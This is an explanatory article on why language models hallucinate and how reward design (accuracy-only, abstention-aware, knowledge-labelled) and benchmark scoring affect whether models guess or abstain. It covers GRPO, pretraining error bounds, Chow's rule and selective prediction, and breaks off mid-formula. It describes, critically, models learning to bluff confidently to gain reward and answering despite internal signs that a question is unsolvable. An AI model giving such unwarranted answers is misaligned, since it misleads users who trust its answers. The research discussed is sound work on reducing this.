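# Training language models to withhold unwarranted answers, compared with training them only to be correct

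## What is an unwarranted answer, and how does it differ from a wrong one?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They answer many factual questions correctly, but they also hallucinate, presenting plausible false statements as fact. To reduce hallucinations, developers can train a model with a signal that rewards only correct answers, so that "I don't know" scores no higher than a false answer. Or they can use a signal that penalises the model for answering when it should have said that it did not know. Comparing these approaches requires distinguishing false answers from answers the model had too little basis to give.

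A model can only guess at a birthday that no text available to it records. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A blind guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, as OpenAI's accompanying article, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), notes.

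The model could instead have abstained by saying something like "I don't know", given a vaguer answer that was more likely to be true, such as "sometime in autumn", or attached a warning to its guess. Kalai and colleagues admit that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is incomplete because it leaves out the last two options, and they call it a "false trichotomy". Its advantage is that a grader can apply it to thousands of responses.

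### Correctness probability and the rates that experiments report

The correctness probability, q, is the chance that the model's answer to a question is correct. A person's birthday is a fixed fact, so "chance" here means how often answers with the same backing are right. For a blind guess at a birthday, q is about 0.003. For Albert Einstein's birthday, which appears in many texts, it is close to 1. The model's stated confidence is separate from q and can be 95% even for a date the model made up. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are correct.

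An answer is unwarranted when q was too low to justify giving it. The threshold depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention. In the birthday example, q was so low that almost any penalty for errors would make answering unwarranted. An answer can be unwarranted but true, or wrong despite good grounds for giving it. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses a near-synonym, "confabulation", for an answer produced without enough knowledge to support it, often a different one each time the question is asked. DeepSeek-V3's three dates fit that description well.

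Researchers rarely measure warrant directly. They count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and compute rates from the counts. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the model abstained.

OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and answered 26% wrongly. Its coverage was therefore 48%, its selective accuracy about 46% (22 out of 48) and its hallucination rate 26%. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong, so its coverage was 99% and its selective accuracy about 24%. It answered about twice as many questions as the newer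 model, but got only two percentage points more right and 49 points more wrong. OpenAI attributes the difference to guessing. This is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways, and the counts don't separate lucky correct answers from the rest.

A model's hallucination rate depends on whether wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions or only of the questions it answered. A model that answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets 5 of them wrong has a rate of 5% across all questions, but anyone who receives an answer from it has a 50% chance of being misled. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how prompts affect abstention, reports wrong answers as a share of answered questions, which is one minus selective accuracy and would be 50% for this model.

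### The lucky guess and the well-supported mistake

An answer can be warranted or unwarranted, and either kind can be true or false. In an example from Zong and colleagues, someone injured in an accident asks a friend how long the law allows for filing a claim, and the friend confidently replies that the limit is a year. If the friend has only watched a lot of courtroom dramas, they should have said "I don't know". A friend who has just filed their own claim in the same court might reasonably answer.

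Suppose the limit is indeed a year. Both friends are then right, but the one with recent experience gave a warranted answer, while the television viewer gave an unwarranted one that happens to be true. Now suppose the legislature shortened the limit last week. Both friends are wrong, but the one who had been through the process still had good grounds for the answer, and the television viewer was still guessing.

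A lucky guess is a problem for training because a grader who checks only the answer marks it correct. A model that guesses a birthday correctly has done the same thing as one that guesses wrong, and it will guess again on the next question, where it will almost certainly be wrong.

An answer can also be warranted but wrong. If a model answers 100 questions and q is 0.95 for each, about five of its answers will be false. Those five were still worth giving on the information available, and the model could have avoided them only by withholding the 95 true ones too, since it couldn't tell them apart. Any model that answers questions with imperfect knowledge will therefore produce some hallucinations, in the sense of plausible false statements presented as fact, even if its judgement about when to answer is faultless.

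Zong and colleagues cite the philosopher Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm of assertion, which says that one should assert something only if one knows it. Nobody can know a falsehood, so a well-supported mistake breaks this norm even if the speaker deserves no blame for it. Warrant in the probabilistic sense is more lenient because it requires only good enough odds of being right, though a lucky guess fails both standards.

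### Questions that have no answer

The birthday question has an answer that the model doesn't know, but some questions have no answer as asked. "In which year did Einstein receive his second Nobel Prize?" rests on a false premise, because he received only one. No guess can be correct, so q is zero. The best response corrects the premise, which takes knowledge rather than an admission of ignorance. "What is the deadline for filing my claim?" leaves out the jurisdiction, so the best response is to ask where the claim arose.

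When a question does have an answer, whether a model should reply depends on the model. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten independent trials. DeepSeek-R1, from the same company, writes out its reasoning before it answers. It spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. Similarly, a model that can search the web may be able to answer a question it could not answer from memory.

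Zong and colleagues study only questions with verifiable answers, excluding unanswerable questions and refusals on safety grounds. This helps when comparing training signals, because if a dataset lists "this question has no answer" as the correct response, a model that says so gets full marks even when it is graded only on correctness. The signals score "I don't know" differently only when an answer exists and the model doesn't know it.

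### Three families of training signal

An accuracy-only reward, also called a binary reward, gives correct answers one score and all other responses, including abstentions, a lower one. For comparison, *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with scores of +1 and −1. Other versions use 1 and 0, which rank responses the same way.

An abstention-aware reward, or ternary reward, ranks a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above an error. Wei and colleagues set the values at +1, 0 and −1, so only answers that turn out to be wrong are penalized. The average reward over a test set, which Wei and colleagues call the truthfulness score, equals accuracy minus the hallucination rate. On the SimpleQA figures above, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 and o4-mini −51 on a scale from −100 to 100. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, higher than either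 of them.

A knowledge-labelled signal also uses a label that records whether the model knew the answer. When the label indicates that it did not, the signal treats answering as the wrong choice. In Wei and colleagues' knowledge-enhanced variant, an abstention on such a question earns +1 and any other response earns −1, even a correct one. The variant can use the ternary values for the remaining questions. The table applies the three rewards to the four cases and to abstention, assuming the labels match what the model knows.

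| Response | Example | Accuracy-only | Abstention-aware | Knowledge-labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted and true | Einstein's birthday, given correctly | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Warranted but false | A date from reference works that share an error | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unwarranted but true | A guessed birthday that happens to be right | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Unwarranted and false | A guessed birthday that is wrong | −1 | −1 | −1 |
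| Abstention where the model knows | "I don't know" about Einstein's birthday | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstention where the model does not know | "I don't know" about the unrecorded birthday | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Only the knowledge-labelled signal penalizes a lucky guess. The abstention-aware reward gives a lucky guess full reward, and discourages guessing only through the average score over many attempts. For example, guessing birthdays at random scores an average of 1/365 − 364/365, or about −0.995, per question, while abstaining scores 0.

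All three signals give the well-supported mistake −1. With an accuracy-only reward, the model would also have received −1 for abstaining, so answering did not lower its score. With the other two, it would have scored higher by abstaining on that question, although over many questions with equally good support, the rewards for correct answers outweigh the penalties for errors.

The knowledge-labelled signal comes closest to grading conduct, but it depends on accurate labels, and each label must be specific to both a model and a question. Wei and colleagues label a question unknown when none of 256 sampled responses is correct, so a question on which the model confidently repeats the same mistake 256 times is also labelled unknown. The abstention-aware reward needs only an answer key and a way to recognise abstentions.

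### Where the signals enter training

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. As OpenAI's article notes, the text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns what text looks like. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. A pretrained model is also not yet an assistant. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's (2025) textbook on the later stages, a model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?"

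In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model questions paired with reference responses, and each update makes the reference response more probable. The reference is usually the correct answer, whether or not the model had any way of knowing it, so the model is trained to answer every time. A knowledge-labelled signal is easy to add at this stage, because developers can replace the reference answer with "I don't know" on the questions that the model cannot answer.

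In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and is given a reward for each one. Lambert describes a recent form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. For factual questions, the checker compares the response with a reference answer. The reward applies to the whole response, and it can make bad responses less likely as well as good ones more likely.

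Wei and colleagues use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. For each question the model produces a group of G responses, and the checker gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every word of the response receives the same advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more probable in future, a negative one makes it less probable, and an advantage of zero leaves its probability unchanged. The effect of training therefore depends only on how a response scored relative to the others in its group.

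Suppose the model gives four responses to the question about the unrecorded birthday: one date that happens to be right, two wrong dates and one "I don't know". The advantages below use the rewards from the table above and a standard deviation computed over the four responses.

| Response | Accuracy-only | Abstention-aware | Knowledge-labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right date, by luck | +1.73 | +1.51 | −0.58 |
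| Each wrong date | −0.58 | −0.90 | −0.58 |
| "I don't know" | −0.58 | +0.30 | +1.73 |

For the abstention-aware column, the rewards are +1, −1, −1 and 0, with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83, so the lucky date gets 1.25/0.83, or 1.51. The accuracy-only reward pushes the model towards the lucky date and away from abstaining, and the knowledge-labelled reward does the opposite. The abstention-aware reward pushes the model towards both, but much more strongly towards the lucky date.

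Such groups are rare, however, because three dates drawn at random include the right one in only about 1 group out of 122. The other 121 each contain three wrong dates and one "I don't know". In these groups, the abstention-aware reward gives the abstention an advantage of +1.73 and each date −0.58. The accuracy-only reward gives all four responses −1, so none differs from the mean and the group provides no training signal. Under that reward, the model's behaviour on this question changes only when a guess is correct.

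## Why does scoring only correctness teach a model to guess?

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and an error and an abstention both earn 0. An answer with probability q of being correct has an expected score of q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q points, while abstaining scores 0. Answering therefore scores better on average whenever q is above zero, even for a birthday guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. This is a dominance argument, because guessing never scores less than abstaining, whatever the true answer is, and sometimes scores more.

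Answering still scores higher on average than abstaining if errors and abstentions both score −1. An answer with probability q of being correct has an expected score of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, while abstaining scores −1. The difference is 2q, compared with q when errors and abstentions both score 0. If a correct answer scores a and everything else scores b, the difference is q(a − b), which is positive whenever a > b and q > 0. Penalising errors discourages guessing only if abstentions don't receive the same penalty.

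Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best choice when a grader awards only 1 or 0, gives every abstention 0 and accepts at least one other response. This holds whatever the test-taker believes about which responses the grader will accept, because some answer always has a chance of being accepted. The proof assumes nothing about how the model works, so it also applies to a model that searches the web and finds nothing useful. If a question has no acceptable answer, guessing and abstaining both score 0, so the model still gains nothing by abstaining.

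Suppose two models with the same knowledge take a test of 100 questions. Both know 60 of the answers and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The model that abstains on those 40 scores 60. The one that guesses averages 64 correct answers and 36 wrong ones, but the score counts only the correct ones.

### Where the false answers come from

A model must also be able to produce plausible guesses, and it learns to do this during pretraining. Kalai and colleagues explain why by relating the task of generating true statements to the simpler task of deciding whether a given statement is valid.

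They imagine a test in which half the items come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and the other half are false statements picked uniformly at random. A pretrained model assigns a probability to every statement, so it can double as a classifier. It accepts a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements, and rejects it otherwise. With |V| for the number of valid statements, the result is

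error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration and is normally small after pretraining.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the classifier can go wrong. First, it may accept a false statement. Each false statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates each accepted one with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. Second, it may reject a true statement because the model gives it too little probability. When δ is small, low-probability statements make up about the same share of the model's output as of the training text. At most |V| of these statements are true, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so true statements can fill little of that share of the output and the rest must be false.

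For answers to questions, |V| and |E| in the formula are the numbers of valid and false responses per question. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If the date never appeared in training, the classifier can do no better than chance. With a misclassification rate of 50% and δ near zero, the bound implies an error rate close to 100% on such questions, provided the answers in the training distribution are dates rather than abstentions.

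Besides missing facts, a model's design can cause misclassification. For example, a model that predicts each word from only the previous two cannot tell whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind". If the sentence starts with "She" and "He" equally often, the model errs at least half the time. Real training text also contains falsehoods, which models may copy, so Kalai and colleagues expect actual error rates to exceed their bound.

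The 20% result for birthdays follows from the same reasoning, although the facts that appear once are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. It may have memorised them. Their number indicates how many facts the training text missed altogether, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the next sighting has roughly a one-in-five chance of being a new species. Kalai and colleagues assume that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, so that knowing one person's birthday says nothing about another's. If s is the share of the N training examples whose fact appears exactly once, then with at least 99% probability

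error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays with s = 20% and δ = 0, this gives a minimum error rate of about 8% when N is one million and 18% when N is 100 million, approaching 20% as the training set grows. Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly tight. A calibrated model that memorises every date it has seen, and picks at random when it must give one it hasn't seen, has an error rate of at most about s.

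### Why a model that can abstain escapes the bound

In this theorem, δ measures miscalibration over the statements to which the model gives a probability above the 1/|E| cut-off. It is the difference between those statements' share of the model's output and their share of the training distribution, which is not the same as a gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is above zero, scaling the probabilities of these statements up or down together would reduce the pretraining loss. Pretraining minimises this loss, so it tends to remove the difference if the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. Kalai and colleagues also cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

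Suppose users ask for the birthdays of 100 people equally often, the text the model imitates always gives a date, and the training examples cover 80 of the people. One model memorises those 80 dates and picks a random date for everyone else. Its δ is zero, and it is wrong on almost 20% of questions. Another model memorises the same dates but says "I don't know" about the other 20 people, so it makes no errors. Because it abstains on 20% of questions and the text never does, its δ is 20%, which cancels the contribution from the missing facts and leaves a bound of zero. The second model is more useful to people asking for birthdays, even though it imitates the text less well.

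Kalai and colleagues call hallucinations inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining and nothing else. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, said in a talk on the work that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. Accuracy, however, cannot reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable, as Kalai and colleagues point out in OpenAI's article. To eliminate hallucination, later training would have to turn a base model into one that says "I don't know" when it lacks an answer, and rewarding only accuracy does not encourage that change.

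### What the reward does inside a training group

If a share p of the responses in a group are correct, GRPO with an accuracy-only reward gives each correct response an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and every other response −√(p/(1 − p)). An abstention therefore gets the same advantage as an error, negative if the group contains a correct answer and zero otherwise, so training never directly reinforces abstaining.

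If a model abstains on a question half the time and 10% of its guesses are right, a group of eight responses has a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of containing at least one correct answer. About a third of the groups therefore push the model towards answering, and the rest provide no signal. As the model abstains less, it guesses more, so more groups contain a correct answer and push it further towards answering. Once it abstains only a quarter of the time, the chance rises to 46%.

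When the model guesses birthdays blindly, few groups contain a correct answer, so training puts little direct pressure on it to guess where guessing is least justified. But the model uses the same parameters for every question, so if training teaches it to answer hard questions that it sometimes gets right, it may also start answering questions it has no chance of getting right.

### Abstention after training on correctness

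*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) shows such a carry-over. The researchers trained four small open models, three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and one from Meta's Llama family, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and an error or an abstention earned 0. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which compares a response's reward with a predicted reward instead of with the rewards of a group, but errors and abstentions still tie.

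Shi and colleagues then tested the models on questions that have no answer. Some came from UMWP, a set of unanswerable mathematics word problems, and others from SelfAware, a set of factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?" They made a third set by having OpenAI's o3-mini remove information from competition problems or make it vague. In one of these problems, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver must find the erased number from the average of the rest. The altered version omits the fact that the integers start at 1. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

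Abstention fell for all four models on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the UMWP questions before training and 8% afterwards. The training set contained no deliberately unanswerable problems, so training on ordinary ones must have caused the drop.

The models could still learn to abstain. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave 1 point for abstaining on those, three of the four models learned to abstain on most unanswerable questions. Each cell in the table shows the figure for ordinary training, then the figure for training with the 10% mix. GSM8K is a set of answerable school mathematics problems.

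| Model | Abstention on UMWP | Abstention on SelfAware | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |

This fits the dominance argument, because "I don't know" is now the correct response to some questions. On the answerable problems, errors and abstentions still both score 0. The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems than the others, and its abstention rate reached about 90% only when that share was 30%. When half the problems were unanswerable, average accuracy on the answerable ones fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for the Llama model.

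The high abstention rates on SelfAware are hard to interpret because all five answerable test sets consisted mainly of mathematics. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question would also have scored close to 100%. The scoring also counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box, so a model that pointed out the missing information in other words got no credit. Some of the drop after ordinary training could therefore be a change in wording. Giving abstentions and errors the same reward is a likely cause of the drop, but long practice on problems that always have an answer might have had a similar effect. Shi and colleagues did not separate the two by training a model on the same answerable problems with a reward that ranks abstentions above errors.

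In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) defined abstention more broadly, as any response that withheld a direct answer, including one that pointed out a missing detail or a false premise. For example, a model cannot answer "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" without knowing the dog's weight. They assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention and tested 20 models. A smaller language model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time.

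Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, were ordinary chatbots fine-tuned to write out their reasoning. They abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science questions. Their final answers often left out doubts expressed in the written reasoning. Allowing more reasoning raised accuracy but generally reduced abstention further. Both models learned from worked examples through supervised fine-tuning, so this comparison shows the effect of imitating reasoning models and doesn't directly show the effect of a reward.

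Tülu 3, an open model family, allows a closer comparison because its developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter series, which started from a Llama base model. Post-training as a whole increased abstention, except on questions with missing context. But the last stage, reinforcement learning with a reward for verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention. This is better evidence about the reward than the 24% figure because it compares the same model before and after that stage. However, it covers only one small model.

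In *AbstentionBench*, model size had almost no effect on the average abstention rate among Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones. *AbstentionBench* does not establish whether the models failed to detect that a question was unanswerable or detected it and answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports the second explanation. It reports that reasoning models' internal states indicate whether a problem is solvable, but the models fail to abstain when it is not. Training that rewarded answering regardless of solvability would likely produce this behavior.

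### Benchmarks as a second source of pressure

Developers also compare models on benchmarks, standard tests with public leaderboards, which can favour guessing even if the training reward does not. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Those nine included GPQA (multiple-choice science questions), Omni-MATH (competition mathematics), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields).

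The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer. Automated graders also sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct, which adds another incentive to bluff.

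The count of nine out of ten probably overstates the pressure to invent facts. IFEval, for instance, includes tasks such as writing a summary of at least 300 words without commas, where "I don't know" would be an odd response. The pressure is greater on Humanity's Last Exam, where all reported scores were below 30% at the time of the survey, so models had many chances to gain from a lucky guess. The exam also reports calibration error, but a model could answer every question wrong and still get a perfect calibration score by stating 0% confidence each time.

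In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that even ideal post-training could be "drowned out" because a model that admits uncertainty would do worse on most of these tests. They support this with the dominance argument and the survey, but they don't measure how much benchmark results influence which models developers keep.

Shi and colleagues tested ordinary training and the 10% mix with four models on five answerable test sets. Ordinary training gave higher accuracy in 14 of the 20 comparisons, the same in five and lower in one. A developer who looked only at these scores would usually choose the model from ordinary training, which almost never abstains, although many of the differences are only one or two percentage points. But a lower accuracy score does not always prevent a release. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it answered slightly fewer SimpleQA questions correctly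 than o4-mini.

The evidence that accuracy-only training reduces abstention is therefore stronger than the evidence that benchmark selection does. The two effects are also hard to separate, because developers can select only from the models that training produces, and benchmark results may influence which reward they use. Researchers could compare the effects by training the same model with an accuracy-only reward and with an abstention-aware reward, saving several versions from each run. They could then pick one version from each run by accuracy and another by a score that penalises errors, and see whether the hallucination rate depends more on the reward or on the selection method.

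## When should a model answer if errors cost points and abstention does not?

Guessing can lower a model's average score only if an error scores less than an abstention. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −λ, where λ is the error penalty. An answer with probability q of being correct then has an expected score of

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−λ) = (1 + λ)q − λ

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better on average whenever q is above the answering threshold

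t = λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 3, one error cancels three correct answers, so the model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. The table gives this threshold for four penalties, along with the expected scores for a question the model probably knows and one it probably doesn't.

| Error penalty λ | Answering threshold t | Expected score at q = 0.9 | Expected score at q = 0.2 |
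|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 | −2.2 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | −7.0 |

The first row is the accuracy-only reward, and the second is the ternary reward that Wei and colleagues use.

Researchers call this Chow's rule, after an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, though later work usually credits the rule to his 1970 paper. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a penalty of 1 for an error, c for a rejection and 0 for a correct label. The machine should reject an input if the most likely label has a probability of at most 1 − c. This is the same threshold, with t = 1 − c, so λ = 3 corresponds to c = 0.25.

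The rule depends only on whether q is above the threshold, not on its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. On a yes/no question, a model that picks the likelier option has a q of at least 50%, so with a penalty of λ = 1, abstaining is never better than answering.

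### One hundred questions under four penalties

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 40 of them q is 0.9, and on the other 60 it is 0.2. If it answers everything, it can expect 36 + 12 = 48 correct answers and 4 + 48 = 52 wrong ones. If it answers only the 40, it can expect 36 correct answers and 4 wrong ones.

| | Answer all 100 | Answer only the 40 | Abstain on all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48 | 36 | 0 |
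| Wrong | 52 | 4 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 48% | 36% | 0% |
| Net score, λ = 1 | −4 | 32 | 0 |
| Net score, λ = 3 | −108 | 24 | 0 |
| Net score, λ = 9 | −420 | 0 | 0 |

The model that answers everything is 12 percentage points more accurate, but its 12 extra correct answers come with 48 extra errors. Guessing therefore lowers the net score once λ exceeds 12/48, or 0.25. For any penalty between 0.25 and 9, the best policy is to answer the 40 and abstain on the 60, although the net scores vary widely over that range. Choosing between λ = 1 and λ = 3 would change the best policy only if the model also faced questions with q between 50% and 75%.

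When the penalty per error, λ, is 9, the 36 correct answers offset the 4 errors, so answering gains the model nothing. Above 9, the best policy is to abstain on everything, even though the model would get nine out of ten of the easier questions right. A model that never answers may therefore have learned the policy that maximises its reward.

### Penalising errors or giving credit for abstaining

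A grader can give partial credit for abstentions instead of deducting points for errors. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention t and an error 0, answering has an expected score of q, and the model should answer when q exceeds t. Setting t = λ/(1 + λ) leads to the same decisions as deducting λ points per error. Adding λ to every score under the penalty and dividing by 1 + λ changes the scores for a correct answer, an abstention and an error from 1, 0 and −λ to 1, t and 0.

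In the example, λ = 3 corresponds to a credit of 0.75. The model that answers everything now scores 48, the one that answers only the 40 scores 36 + 60 × 0.75 = 81, and the one that always abstains scores 75. The order is the same as with the penalty. Always abstaining scored only 24 points less than the best policy with the penalty, so the 75 here is less generous than it looks.

GRPO cannot distinguish the two schemes at all, because its advantages are unaffected by adding a constant to every reward or changing their scale.

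More generally, if a correct answer scores C, an abstention A and an error E, with C the highest, the threshold is

t = (A − E)/(C − E)

An accuracy-only reward gives an abstention the same score as an error (A = E), so the threshold for answering is 0. A reward discourages guessing more as the gap between its scores for an abstention and an error grows relative to the gap between its scores for a correct answer and an error.

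### Negative marking in exams

People face the same choice in multiple-choice exams with negative marking. If a question has five options and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, the threshold is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. A blind guess has a 20% chance of being right, so it neither gains nor loses points on average. A candidate who can rule out three of the options has a 50% chance and gains 0.375 points on average by choosing between the other two. Over 20 such questions, a candidate who guesses scores 7.5 points more on average than one who leaves them blank.

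The rule maximises the average score, but candidates often need to reach a pass mark, which can be a good reason to depart from it. Someone who already has enough points may prefer not to risk them, while someone just short of the mark may do better to guess even at odds below the threshold. A training reward normally has no pass mark, so this reason doesn't justify a model omitting questions it would probably get right. But we can't tell from a blank answer or a model's "I don't know" alone whether the candidate or model lacked the knowledge, underestimated it or was too cautious to use it.

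### Selective prediction

Chow's rule requires a known penalty. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) argue that penalties are often hard to specify, giving the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver. A user may find it easier to choose an acceptable error rate, which is the usual approach in selective prediction, the study of predictors that can decline to predict.

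El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define a selective classifier as a pair (f, g). The function f makes a prediction for each input x, and g(x) is 1 if the system gives that prediction and 0 if it withholds it. They also allow values in between, for systems that decide at random. Coverage is then E[g(x)], the average of g over the inputs, and the average loss on the inputs that the system answers is the

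selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Here y is the right answer and ℓ is the loss, normally 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. With that loss, selective risk is one minus selective accuracy.

Usually, g compares a confidence score with a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises coverage and, if the score is informative, also raises risk. The risk–coverage curve plots this trade-off. In the 100-question example, suppose the model's confidence ranks the 40 easier questions above the 60 harder ones but is uninformative within each set. The expected risk is 10% up to a coverage of 40%, then rises to 24% at a coverage of 50%, 45% at 80% and 52% at 100%.

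The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. It is about 0.27 for this model and would be 0.52 if its confidence were random. Ranking all 48 correct answers first would lower it to 0.17, but that would require confidence scores that distinguish lucky guesses from wrong ones. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, report the excess over this ideal. For this model, the excess is about 0.10, and it measures poor ranking separately from lack of knowledge.

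*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways of choosing a point on the curve. A user can set a maximum risk and ask for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and ask for the lowest risk. Neither is the same as setting an error penalty, which applies to each answer separately. A limit on the average error rate allows some guesses if enough of the other answers are well supported. With a maximum selective risk of 25%, the model in the example can answer the 40 easier questions and 10 of the harder ones, because the expected 12 errors make up only 24% of the 50 answers. Chow's rule with a threshold of 75% would reject those 10, since each has only a 20% chance of being right.

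Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to make a trained image classifier meet a limit on its error rate. Their algorithm sorts labelled images by the classifier's confidence and searches for a cut-off above which a statistical upper bound on the error rate stays below the limit. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the classifier was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it had to label them all. With a limit of 1%, it labelled 79% of the test images and was wrong on 0.9% of those. The guarantee holds with 99.9% probability, but only if new images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

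An error limit of zero is much harder to meet. El-Yaniv and Wiener analysed learners that must never err, in the favourable case where the labels contain no mistakes and one of the candidate classifiers is perfect. The best strategy is to answer only when all the candidates that fit the training data agree. Coverage then approaches 100% as the training set grows if there are finitely many candidates, but with infinitely many, in some cases the learner must reject every input to guarantee zero errors.

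### A loss that training can minimise

So far the decision to abstain has come after training. To train a classifier to make that decision itself, developers need a loss that gradient descent can minimise. The natural loss, which is 1 for an error, c for an abstention and 0 for a correct label, is unsuitable. A small change in the model's parameters usually leaves its decision and therefore the loss unchanged, so the gradient is zero. When the decision does change, the loss jumps. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes minimising this loss directly as intractable for most classes of model.

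The usual solution is to treat abstention as an extra label and to minimise a smooth substitute. Suppose there are n ordinary labels, and the model gives a score s₁ to sₙ to each of them and a score sₙ₊₁ to abstaining. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ₊₁))

For a training example whose correct label is y, one such substitute is

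L = −log p_y − (1 − c) log pₙ₊₁

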